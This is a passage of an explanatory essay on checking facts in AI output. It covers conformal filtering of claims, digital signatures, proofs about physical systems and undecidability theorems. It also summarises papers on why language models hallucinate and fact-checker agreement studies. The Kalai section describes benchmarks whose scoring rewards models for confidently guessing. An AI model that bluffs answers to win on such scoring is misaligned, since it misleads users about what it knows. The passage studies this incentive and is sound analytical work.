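2. The system gives every claim a confidence score. One way is to ask the model the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, the operator notes r, the highest score of any wrong claim. If the system had deleted everything up to and including that score, only correct claims would have remained. An answer with no wrong claims gets the lowest possible r.
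4. The operator sorts the n values of r from smallest to largest and takes the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. From each new answer, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.72, an answer about the Eiffel Tower might come out as follows (the scores are invented).

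| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 0.99 | Kept |
| It opened in 1889 | 0.91 | Kept |
| It is 330 metres tall | 0.64 | Deleted, although true |
| It has four lifts | 0.35 | Deleted (it has eight) |

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses the new answer's own value of r, which nobody knows. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its r is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the values are sorted from lowest to highest. With probability 90/100 it is in one of the first 90, and so no higher than the threshold. Every wrong claim in the new answer then scores at or below the threshold, so the system deletes it.

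The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the system would then have to delete far more correct claims to meet it. An empty answer counts as correct, so a system can always meet its target by returning nothing. With a 10% error target and fewer than nine calibration answers, it would have to return nothing every time.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three data sets. On the biographies from FActScore, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without errors from under a third to about 80%. The method cut a paragraph about Zamfir Arbore, a Romanian activist, down to his years of birth and death, his occupation and his origin. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

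#### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration answers and over new questions, so it is more useful to an operator with thousands of users than to someone reading one answer. Suppose half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones. The system could meet its target if 98% of its answers about famous people and 82% of its answers about obscure people were correct. A historian who asks only about obscure people would then get a wrong answer 18% of the time instead of 10%.

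An operator also has only one set of calibration answers, which may be unrepresentative by chance. The tests used 25 answers for calibration, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data. More calibration answers would reduce this variation.

"Correct" means correct according to the people who marked the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto marked the answers themselves with the help of Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They also counted subjective claims as correct. If annotators consistently miss one type of error, the threshold doesn't protect against it, and no one can detect the problem from the formula.

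The guarantee fails when new questions differ from the old ones, because the new value of r is then no longer equally likely to be in any position. Suppose an operator had calibrated a system in February 2022 with questions about famous buildings. A month later, after a new antenna had made the Tower taller, the model would still have given the Tower's height as 324 metres in every sample, with a high confidence score, and the answer would have passed the threshold. One such error hardly changes the average, but an election changes the right answer to many questions at once. A similar problem arises if the operator installs a new model without recalibrating, or if users start asking about medicine instead of architecture.

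Later work has reduced some of these limitations. The simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for each type of question, so that the 90% figure holds for obscure people as well as famous ones. Each type then needs its own labelled answers. In 2024 Cherian, Gibbs and Candès developed a more flexible version that covers overlapping groups and can relax the target for a hard question instead of deleting nearly the whole answer. In 2025 Rubin-Toles and colleagues adapted the method to chains of reasoning, where a step is useless if the system has deleted an earlier step it relies on. None of these methods protects against changes that the calibration data don't reflect, so operators have to keep collecting and labelling new answers.

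### What a signature establishes

Fact-checkers and annotators both rely on records, which someone may have forged or altered. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. Changing even one digit in the file, such as 330 to 331, would change the fingerprint, and the check would fail.

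If the Council on Vertical Urbanism signed its page, a checker could certify that the Council published the figure of 330 metres. Great Towers could also sign its page, which says "324 meters today!", and that signature would be just as valid. As with Solatorio's signed World Bank records, a signature shows who published a figure and that it hasn't been changed since it was signed, but not whether it is accurate.

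A signed date would have helped here, though, because a reader who knew the 324-metre figure came from before March 2022 would realise it could be out of date. The date has to come from a timestamping service the reader trusts, since publishers can put any date in their own files.

Content Credentials apply the same idea to photographs, videos and other media. They are a signed record of which camera or program produced a file and what edits followed. An industry group called C2PA developed the standard format. A newspaper can use them to show that a picture is the one its photographer took, but the scene could still have been staged, or the camera pointed at a screen displaying a fake. An authentic photograph can also mislead if its caption gives the wrong year or city. Missing credentials are little evidence that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures have none and many programs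 remove them when saving a file.

Signatures also depend on publishers keeping their keys secret. If a thief copies a publisher's secret key, the thief's forgeries will pass every check until the publisher withdraws the key. Someone, usually a company that issues certificates, also has to confirm that a public key belongs to the Council and not to an impostor with a similar name. These companies and the publisher's security practices become part of the trusted base.

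### Proofs about physical systems

Some researchers want to go further and prove how machines will behave in the physical world. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that such proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the machine affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the machine meets the specification according to the world model.

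Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second. In the world model, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 100/10 = 10 metres, so if it starts to brake 12 metres from the wall, a checker can prove that it stops in time. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres and hits the wall at 2 metres per second, even though the proof is valid, because the premise about its braking was false.

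Engineers can weaken the premise by assuming only that the braking is at least 4. A drone that starts to brake 13 metres from the wall will then stop in time for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues favour cautious limits of this kind, including limits on the probability of harm. But the evidence that the braking never falls below 4 has to come from flight tests, which can't cover every gust of wind or failing motor.

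#### The case against

Critics of these proposals argue that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach for the threats that matter most. They draw a comparison with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in that software, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the dust or the landing itself. The critics estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions, so such a proof doesn't cover the other four fifths.

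Biology is far harder to model than braking. One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't produce anything dangerous. The critics argue that predicting whether an unfamiliar virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. A recent map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

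Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the work of formal verification. Their critics accept that AI will help find proofs but see less evidence that it will supply accurate models and measurements.

#### The replies

Defenders say that the critics have attacked a stronger proposal than the real one. The proposed DNA synthesiser only has to be unable to make certain known pathogens, so nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful. Other examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a chip that works only in a permitted location.

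This is a good reply for those examples. Comparing an order with a list of forbidden sequences is an ordinary computation, and a proof that the software rejects every match needs no model of the body. But the narrower specification also guarantees less. Unless somebody adds these cases, it doesn't cover a new pathogen that isn't listed, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them elsewhere. The hardware must also behave as the proof assumes. The two sides therefore agree more than they appear to about what a proof can establish, and they mainly disagree about how many serious threats such narrow specifications can cover.

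The critics also ask how a buyer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and checking could require taking it apart. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because its users can't inspect the computer it runs on. As a partial solution, some chips can sign a statement of which program they are running. A user could compare that statement with the program named in the certificate, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

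## What no checker can decide

Claims about the physical world depend on measurements that may be wrong. Arithmetic doesn't depend on measurement, but no program can correctly answer every question about the whole numbers. Logicians proved this in the 1930s, and some researchers have since used similar arguments to conclude that language models will always make things up.

### Why no program answers every arithmetic question

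Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a method that works out, for any program P and any input x, whether P eventually halts on x. Suppose someone had a program H that always gave an answer and was always right. They could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input:

1. D asks H whether P halts when its input is its own text.
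2. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "no", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "doesn't halt". H is wrong either way, so no program can correctly decide whether any given program will halt on a given input. Alan Turing published a version of this result in 1936.

To apply the halting problem to arithmetic, one has to write "program P halts on input x" as a sentence about whole numbers. A program's run is a list of snapshots of its memory, and one number can encode a whole list. Take a program that applies the rule from the Collatz conjecture until it reaches 1. Starting from 4, it halves the number twice, which gives the list 4, 2, 1. Using these as the exponents of the first three primes encodes the run as 2⁴ × 3² × 5¹ = 720. "The program halts on 4" then means that there is a number, such as 720,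 whose prime exponents begin with 4, follow the program's rule at each step and end with 1.

In most programs each snapshot must also record every variable and the current line of code, but the method is the same. Gödel showed how to express such lists using only addition, multiplication and logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". A program that answered every arithmetic question correctly could therefore do the job of H, which is impossible.

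No single program answers all of these questions correctly, but for each question, some program answers it correctly. The answer is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets that question right.

### Gödel's theorem

The halting argument also shows that no reasonable set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. A theory is sound if everything it proves about whole numbers is true. This is a stronger requirement than soundness for a checker, which only has to reject conclusions that don't follow from the premises.

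Suppose T is a sound theory whose axioms a program can list. A program can then list T's theorems by working through every possible proof. If T could prove or refute every arithmetic sentence, a program could solve the halting problem by searching that list for "P halts on x" or its negation. One of the two would eventually appear, and it would be correct because T is sound. No program can solve the halting problem, so T neither proves nor refutes some arithmetic sentence. Either that sentence or its negation is true, so T fails to prove at least one truth.

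We can even construct an example. Let G be a program that takes the text of a program P and searches T's theorems for the sentence "P never halts on its own text". If G finds that sentence, it halts. Now run G on its own text. If it halted, it would have found a proof that it never halts, and T would have proved something false. Since T is sound, G runs forever, and T can't prove that it does.

Someone who believes that T is sound can add "G runs forever on its own text" as a new axiom. But the larger theory has its own version of G, and so does every theory made by repeating this step. The same is true of Lean's logic if it is sound, so "not proved" will always be the right verdict on some true sentences, however fast computers become. Gödel's 1931 proof did not use programs. A later version assumes only that the theory is consistent and includes some basic arithmetic.

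### Tarski's theorem

A program can't compute which arithmetic sentences are true, but perhaps a formula could still define them. In 1933 Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can. Give every sentence φ a code number, written ⌜φ⌝. A truth formula for arithmetic would be a formula True(x) for which

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

holds for every sentence φ. It would hold for the code number of "2 + 2 = 4", for example, but not for that of "2 + 2 = 5".

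Tarski's proof constructs a sentence that denies its own truth. Formulas with a blank, x, also have code numbers. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence produced by writing n into the blank of formula number n. A program can calculate d, so arithmetic can express it. Suppose True(x) exists.

1. Take the formula "not True(d(x))" and call its code number b.
2. Write b into its own blank. This gives the sentence "not True(d(b))", which we can call λ.
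3. By definition, d(b) is the code number of λ. So λ amounts to "not True(⌜λ⌝)".
4. But True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, because True works for every sentence. So λ is true exactly when it isn't, which is a contradiction.

Arithmetic can, however, express "T proves φ", because a number can encode a proof just as it can encode a program's run. Since provability in T has a formula and truth doesn't, the two can't be the same, which is another way to reach Gödel's conclusion.

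A language stronger than that of arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic. The definition starts with simple sentences and builds up to complex ones. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and "every number has property F" is true if 0 has it, 1 has it, and so on. Lean's logic can express this definition, but it can't define truth for all of its own sentences, which would take a still stronger language. A definition of truth also doesn't provide a way to find out which sentences are true. For example, it specifies what it means for the Collatz conjecture to be true, but doesn't help prove or disprove it.

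### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Such a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Whether a program does its job is usually a property of this kind, so the tool programmers would like, one that could check this for any program, cannot exist.

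No tool can always determine whether a program sorts correctly, because such a tool would solve the halting problem. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the user's list. Q sorts every list if P halts on x, and otherwise never gets to the sorting. Determining whether Q sorts would therefore determine whether P halts on x.

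Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, or whether a program halts within a million steps, which anyone can check by running it that long. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many possible states, so in principle a tool could detect an endless loop by waiting for a state to repeat. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is rarely practical.

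### What programs can still decide

These limits do not apply to large parts of mathematics. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a program can decide every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" is such a sentence, because "a is odd" can be written as "a = k + k + 1 for some k". A program can therefore decide whether it is true without anyone supplying a proof.

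Presburger arithmetic covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any program that can decide all its sentences needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for the hardest sentences of length n, for some constant c greater than zero. If c were 0.1, a sentence with 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, more than any computer could ever carry out. Many useful sentences take far fewer steps.

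Tarski found a similar method for the real numbers, which include fractions and numbers such as √2, that handles multiplication as well as addition. It turns a question about whether a solution exists into a condition that a computer can test. For example, x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² ≥ 4c. Statements about real numbers are easier to decide than statements about whole numbers because the language can't single out the whole numbers among the reals, so the encoding of program runs doesn't work. Tarski's method can also decide the claim that the braking drone stops before it reaches the wall. The general methods can again take doubly exponential time.

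A checker that may decline to answer is not affected either. The halting argument requires H to answer every time. If H can reply "not proved" when asked about D, there is no contradiction.

### Are errors by language models inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) apply a diagonal argument to language models. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function f, and that a trained model is a program that always produces an output. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

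Their proof lists all the models in a given set, at all stages of training, and then all possible inputs. It then constructs f so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. An invented example shows how this works:

| | Symbol for gold? | 3 + 4? | Capital of France? |
|---|---|---|---|
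| Model 1 | **Au** | 7 | Paris |
| Model 2 | Au | **7** | Lyon |
| Model 3 | Ag | 8 | **Paris** |
| "Correct" answer | Anything but Au | Anything but 7 | Anything but Paris |

Every model is now wrong at least once. In a second version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers given by all the models listed up to that point. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

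The table also shows why this proof has little to do with ordinary errors. The proof defines the "truth" so that it contradicts the models, which means gold's symbol has to be something other than Au. It shows that for any set of models that a program can list, there is some possible truth that they all get wrong, but not that the actual truth is one of these. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because the proof's formal world is part of the real one, but this only works for questions that people could really ask.

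Some requests are impossible for a language model to fulfil. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which extends the argument to models that choose their words at random, gives the example "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model writes is wrong, and refusing doesn't complete the task. Xu and colleagues also list problems that are too hard for models with limited computing time, including Presburger arithmetic and writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so no model can write them all in time polynomial in n. A model could reply that the list is too long, and most users would accept that, but the reply counts as an error if only the full list is assumed to be correct.

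Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also write that their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. The second claim needs qualifying, because a model with a fixed database and a calculator is still a program, and one could construct a different "truth" that contradicts that program's answers. The database helps because it contains answers about the actual world, which nobody designed to contradict the model.

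#### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But infinitely many errors need not be frequent. Suppose users ask the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from the 21st onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error less than once in a million questions.

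Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this into a theorem. They accept the negative result and even strengthen it, by constructing a single truth about which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. But they also prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, whatever the truth is, if three conditions hold:

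- The training questions are independent random samples of the questions that users ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable, and every question has at least one acceptable answer.
- There is enough training data.

The method in the proof memorises every training example and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and a large enough training set will include nearly all the short ones that users are likely to ask. A longer list of memorised answers can always cover more of what people ask, though no list can cover everything.

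"Enough" data can be an impractically large amount. There are over 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 letters and spaces, and the data needed grows with the number of possible questions. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method avoids this exponential growth without assuming something about language or the truth. Real models can learn from far less data because language and facts have patterns, but the theorem doesn't show how much less. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that diagonal arguments make frequent errors unavoidable, but it doesn't imply that errors will soon be rare.

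The first condition also fails in practice, as it can for conformal prediction, because users ask about events after training. Some also look for questions that the model gets wrong, and a low average error rate gives little protection against such questions.

Even a question that nobody can settle may have a good answer. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. A model can correctly reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

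### Can a program learn to detect errors?

If models keep making mistakes, a second program might learn to recognise them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that learns only from true statements. There is a list of possible worlds, each represented by the set of statements true in it. One is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the actual world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and it can check whether the model would produce a given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles permanently on the right answer to whether the model ever states something false.

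Suppose the statements are "order 1 has shipped", "order 2 has shipped" and so on. In one possible world, every order has shipped. In each of the others, only the orders up to some number have. The model's output states that all of them have shipped. The detector is shown that order 1 has shipped, then order 2, and so on. If every order has shipped, the detector must at some point report that the model makes no errors, say after order 500. But it would have been shown the same statements in a world where only 500 orders had shipped and the list then began to repeat. If it never changes its report, it is wrong in that world. If it changes its report after enough repeats, someone can show it order 501 and continue until it switches back, then repeat the whole process. Every order eventually appears in the list, but the detector never settles on an answer, so no detector works in all these worlds.

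Karbasi and colleagues prove that error detection is possible exactly when the detector could identify the actual world from true statements alone. Once it has identified that world, it can search the model's statements for one that is false there. Conversely, a learner with an error detector can go through a list of possible worlds, treating each as if it were a model's output. True statements eventually rule out any world that lacks some of them, and the detector rules out worlds that include false ones. The first world on the list to survive both tests is eventually the right one.

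This equivalence holds, but one of the paper's examples doesn't illustrate it. In that example, world i contains the multiples of i, and Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for these worlds. That is true of many collections of worlds, but this one has a detector. If the true statements are 12, 18, 8 and so on, their greatest common divisor falls from 12 to 6 to 2 and eventually settles on the right i. The detector then only has to check whether every number the model produces is divisible by i.

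#### What labelled errors add

The result changes completely if experts also label false statements. The detector then receives every possible statement, marked true or false, and checks whether the model would produce any of the false ones. If only 500 orders have shipped but the model would say that order 501 has too, the detector eventually reaches that statement, marked false, and reports that the model is wrong. If the model makes no errors, the detector is right from the start. This works for every list of possible worlds.

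Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training methods that use human feedback. The result helps explain why examples of errors are so useful, but the detector finds an error only once an expert has labelled that very statement, and real detectors have to classify statements that nobody has labelled. Detection can also take arbitrarily long, so while the detector has found nothing, users can't tell whether the model is free of errors or has one that the detector hasn't found yet. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some are wrong.

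Whether a chatbot ever states something false is also a different question from the one users ask. Every current chatbot is already known to do so. The shop's owner wants to know whether one particular sentence is false, and a fact-checker can often find out by consulting a source that records the relevant fact.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) look for causes in how developers train and test models. They start with the base model, which has been trained only to imitate a large collection of text, and assume this text contains no false statements. Even then, the model will produce some, because it has to spread its probabilities over many plausible statements and can't always distinguish the valid ones from the invalid.

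Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model's probabilities can serve as a classifier, which accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The reason is that the model produces each error the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/|E|. When the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model has assigned that statement little probability, which leaves more for errors. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model is calibrated, as the difference between how often training text and the model's own text score above the threshold. It tends to be small after this first stage of training, because if it were large, a simple adjustment could improve the model.

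#### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work one out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about a fact the model has never seen, and this way of estimating goes back to Turing. The model can only guess at an unseen birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

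The full theorem subtracts δ and some other corrections. With 100 million training examples, the other corrections reduce the 20% to about 18%. The theorem assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, so it doesn't apply to facts that a model could infer from others.

These errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that all language models must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could avoid ever being wrong by replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be useless for most purposes.

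#### Why "I don't know" loses marks

Developers continue training models after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of getting a date right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

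They propose telling the model in advance how confident it has to be. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should decline. At 95% it would gain half a point.

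A later experiment supports the idea that rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training. The reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The experiment shows that developers can trade some answers for fewer mistakes, but it doesn't establish that benchmark scoring caused the errors of existing chatbots.

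### How much the limits explain

Most everyday errors have little to do with undecidable questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. If the error had come from a limit on what programs can compute, no other model could have avoided it. DeepSeek-V3 probably had trouble because it processes text in chunks of several letters.

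DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, despite being told to answer only if it knew. The date is easy to store and look up, so uncomputability can't explain the errors. The model either lacked the fact or couldn't recall it, and guessed.

If a model guesses about facts it has rarely or never seen, it should also make more errors about obscure people than about famous ones. The FActScore study's results fit this prediction, since Wikipedia supported far fewer of ChatGPT's claims about obscure people. A diagonal argument doesn't explain the difference, because a date of birth is equally computable for a celebrity and a minor official. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from missing facts and how much from an incentive to guess, and Wikipedia's thinner coverage of obscure people may have contributed too.

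Search can supply many missing facts, but the model still has an incentive to guess when search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that search also doesn't help with miscounting letters. Their theory doesn't cover misunderstandings such as a user asking about "phones", meaning landlines, and the model answering about mobile phones, because the mistake isn't visible from the question and answer alone.

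Even in formal verification, claims usually go unproved for more ordinary reasons than Gödel's theorem. This is probably true of the VERINA programs that Claude Opus 4.6 could not prove correct or incorrect, and a better model or more attempts might settle many of them.

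## Disputed facts and the bodies that rule on them

More attempts to prove the claim "The minimum-wage rise eliminated many jobs" won't settle it. People who have read the same studies still disagree about it, for several unrelated reasons.

### Four disagreements in one sentence

The word "many" is vague. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour would reduce employment in 2025 by 1.4 million workers, or 0.9%. Opponents could quote the first figure and supporters the second, and both would be reporting the estimate accurately.

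Some philosophers treat a vague sentence as true if it is true under every reasonable way of making it precise, and false if it is false under all of them. Suppose the reasonable thresholds for "many jobs" run from 10,000 to 100,000. The sentence "The state lost many jobs" is then true if the state lost 150,000 jobs, false if it lost 2,000, and neither if it lost 40,000. A checker could apply this rule, but someone has to choose 10,000 and 100,000, and "reasonable threshold" is as vague as "many". The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues instead that "many" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. If he is right, the sentence is either true or false for a loss of 40,000 jobs, but no arbiter could find out which.

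Even with an agreed threshold, nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without a minimum wage increase. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after. Average staffing rose by 0.59 full-time workers per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, so they estimated that the increase added 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 full-time workers per restaurant.

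This assumes that New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania. If its restaurants would have added one worker each anyway, the same survey implies a loss of 0.41 workers per restaurant. David Neumark and William Wascher repeated the comparison with payroll records and found that the increase had reduced employment. Card and Krueger replied with government data that showed little effect.

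The answer also depends on which studies one counts. Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the American research in 2022 and found that about 79% of the studies' preferred estimates were negative. In 2009 Hristos Doucouliagos and Tom Stanley examined 1,474 estimates from 64 studies and concluded that researchers and journals favoured negative results. They found little or no effect after correcting for this. Both reviews can be right, because most published estimates may be negative even if the true effect is close to zero, but a fact-checker who cites only one of them favours one side of the dispute.

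Differing values are a further source of dispute. The CBO also expected the $15 minimum wage to lift 0.9 million people out of poverty. Two economists can accept both estimates and still disagree about whether the policy was worth it, and someone who thinks it wasn't may be quicker to call the job losses "many". Values also affect how much evidence people demand. Someone who thinks overlooking job losses is worse than exaggerating them will accept the claim on weaker evidence.

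### The problem of the criterion

The economists could agree to let an expert body decide. They would first want to know how often it is right, which they could measure by giving it claims they already know to be true or false. But somebody needed a reliable method to establish those answers, and the economists can ask how often that method is right.

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described a circular problem around 200 CE. To settle a dispute about the standard of truth, people need an accepted standard, but to agree on one they must first settle the dispute. In his 1973 lecture *The Problem of the Criterion*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm put the problem as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? Answering either seems to require first answering the other. Unlike Tarski's theorem, which limits what a formal language can define, the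 problem arises for any method of finding things out.

A checker could return "not proved" for every claim about the world, just as sceptics suspend judgment, but the shop's owner would still have to decide whether to pay the refund.

Other philosophers start with a method, such as trusting only what experience supports, and accept whatever follows from it. Chisholm objected that the choice of method is then arbitrary, and that a strict method can rule out things we plainly know. He preferred particularism, which starts with clear cases of knowledge and rejects any method that gets them wrong. Researchers take this approach when they mix sentences with known labels into those they give to specialists, as Huang and colleagues did. Chisholm admitted that particularism takes for granted that we know some things, which sceptics question. It also helps least with the questions people most want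 an arbiter to settle, because a good record on the heights of buildings is weak evidence of good judgment about wages.

A compromise is to start with both methods and cases, and to revise whichever seems less credible when they conflict. Seo and colleagues used a model's disagreements to find wrong labels, then used the corrected labels to rank the models. This approach can miss a mistake that a method and its test cases share, because the two will still agree.

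Reliabilists deny that a method must pass a test before it can give anyone knowledge. On their view, a child with good eyesight knows there is a cup on the table without having studied vision. This explains how knowledge can begin, but it doesn't help someone choose between two institutions that both claim to be reliable. An institution also can't prove its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with its earlier ones.

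### How far fact-checkers agree

Institutions are easier to compare with one another than with the truth. Several researchers have compared professional fact-checkers in this way, partly in response to a dispute about whether fact-checking makes sense at all.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat ambiguous political statements as if they had plain answers. They wrote that fact-checkers choose statements without a consistent rule, may split one statement into several facts or merge several into one, and rate predictions and claims about causes, which nobody can check against a record. The last objection applies to the minimum-wage sentence.

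Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from a few examples, and that fact-checkers reached consistent verdicts about political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 elections. Uscinski answered that fact-checkers can agree and still be wrong, since they may share sources and biases. He is right, but agreement between people who separately checked the same public record is still some evidence that their verdict is accurate. Agreement is much weaker evidence for claims about causes, because the fact-checkers may all rely on the same assumption.

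Later results seem to conflict. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had examined only about one in ten statements. In an earlier draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes, their ratings had a Cohen's κ of 0.52. This statistic is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases in which two raters agree and c is the share expected by chance. It can be low even when agreement looks high. If two raters each called 90% of claims false at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they really agreed on 91%, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5.

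Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find 749 claims by Snopes that matched claims by PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why they differed:

- In 98, the organisations used different rating scales. Snopes has labels such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned".
- In 59, they focused on different parts of the claim. Both knew that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False" rather than "False" because office budgets had gone up.
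- In 57, the claims only looked alike.
- In 13, they had checked the claim at different times.
- In one, the verdicts conflicted.

The university's press release, *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), explains that the one conflict arose from the word "anyone", which PolitiFact took to mean "any American".

"One conflict in 749" understates the disagreement between fact-checkers. It makes sense to exclude claims that were really different, but much of a fact-checker's job is deciding which part of a sentence matters. If the 59 differences in focus also count as disagreements, the total is 60, or 8%, still well below the 30% whose labels differed.

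Much of the remaining gap between the studies comes from their samples. Lim looked at statements by presidential candidates, who often choose their words to be defensible. The fact-checkers agreed on the obvious truths and falsehoods but less on the cases in between. Snopes also checks many internet rumours, which are often simply false. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, separated the choice of statements from the scale used to rate them. The *Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on which of Donald Trump's statements were false, but only moderately on how deceptive they were.

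Agreement among fact-checkers also depends on the subject. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and others in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only one of them checked claims about the influence of racism. As Poynter (2017) noted, assigning a rating is "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

### From fact-checkers to user notes

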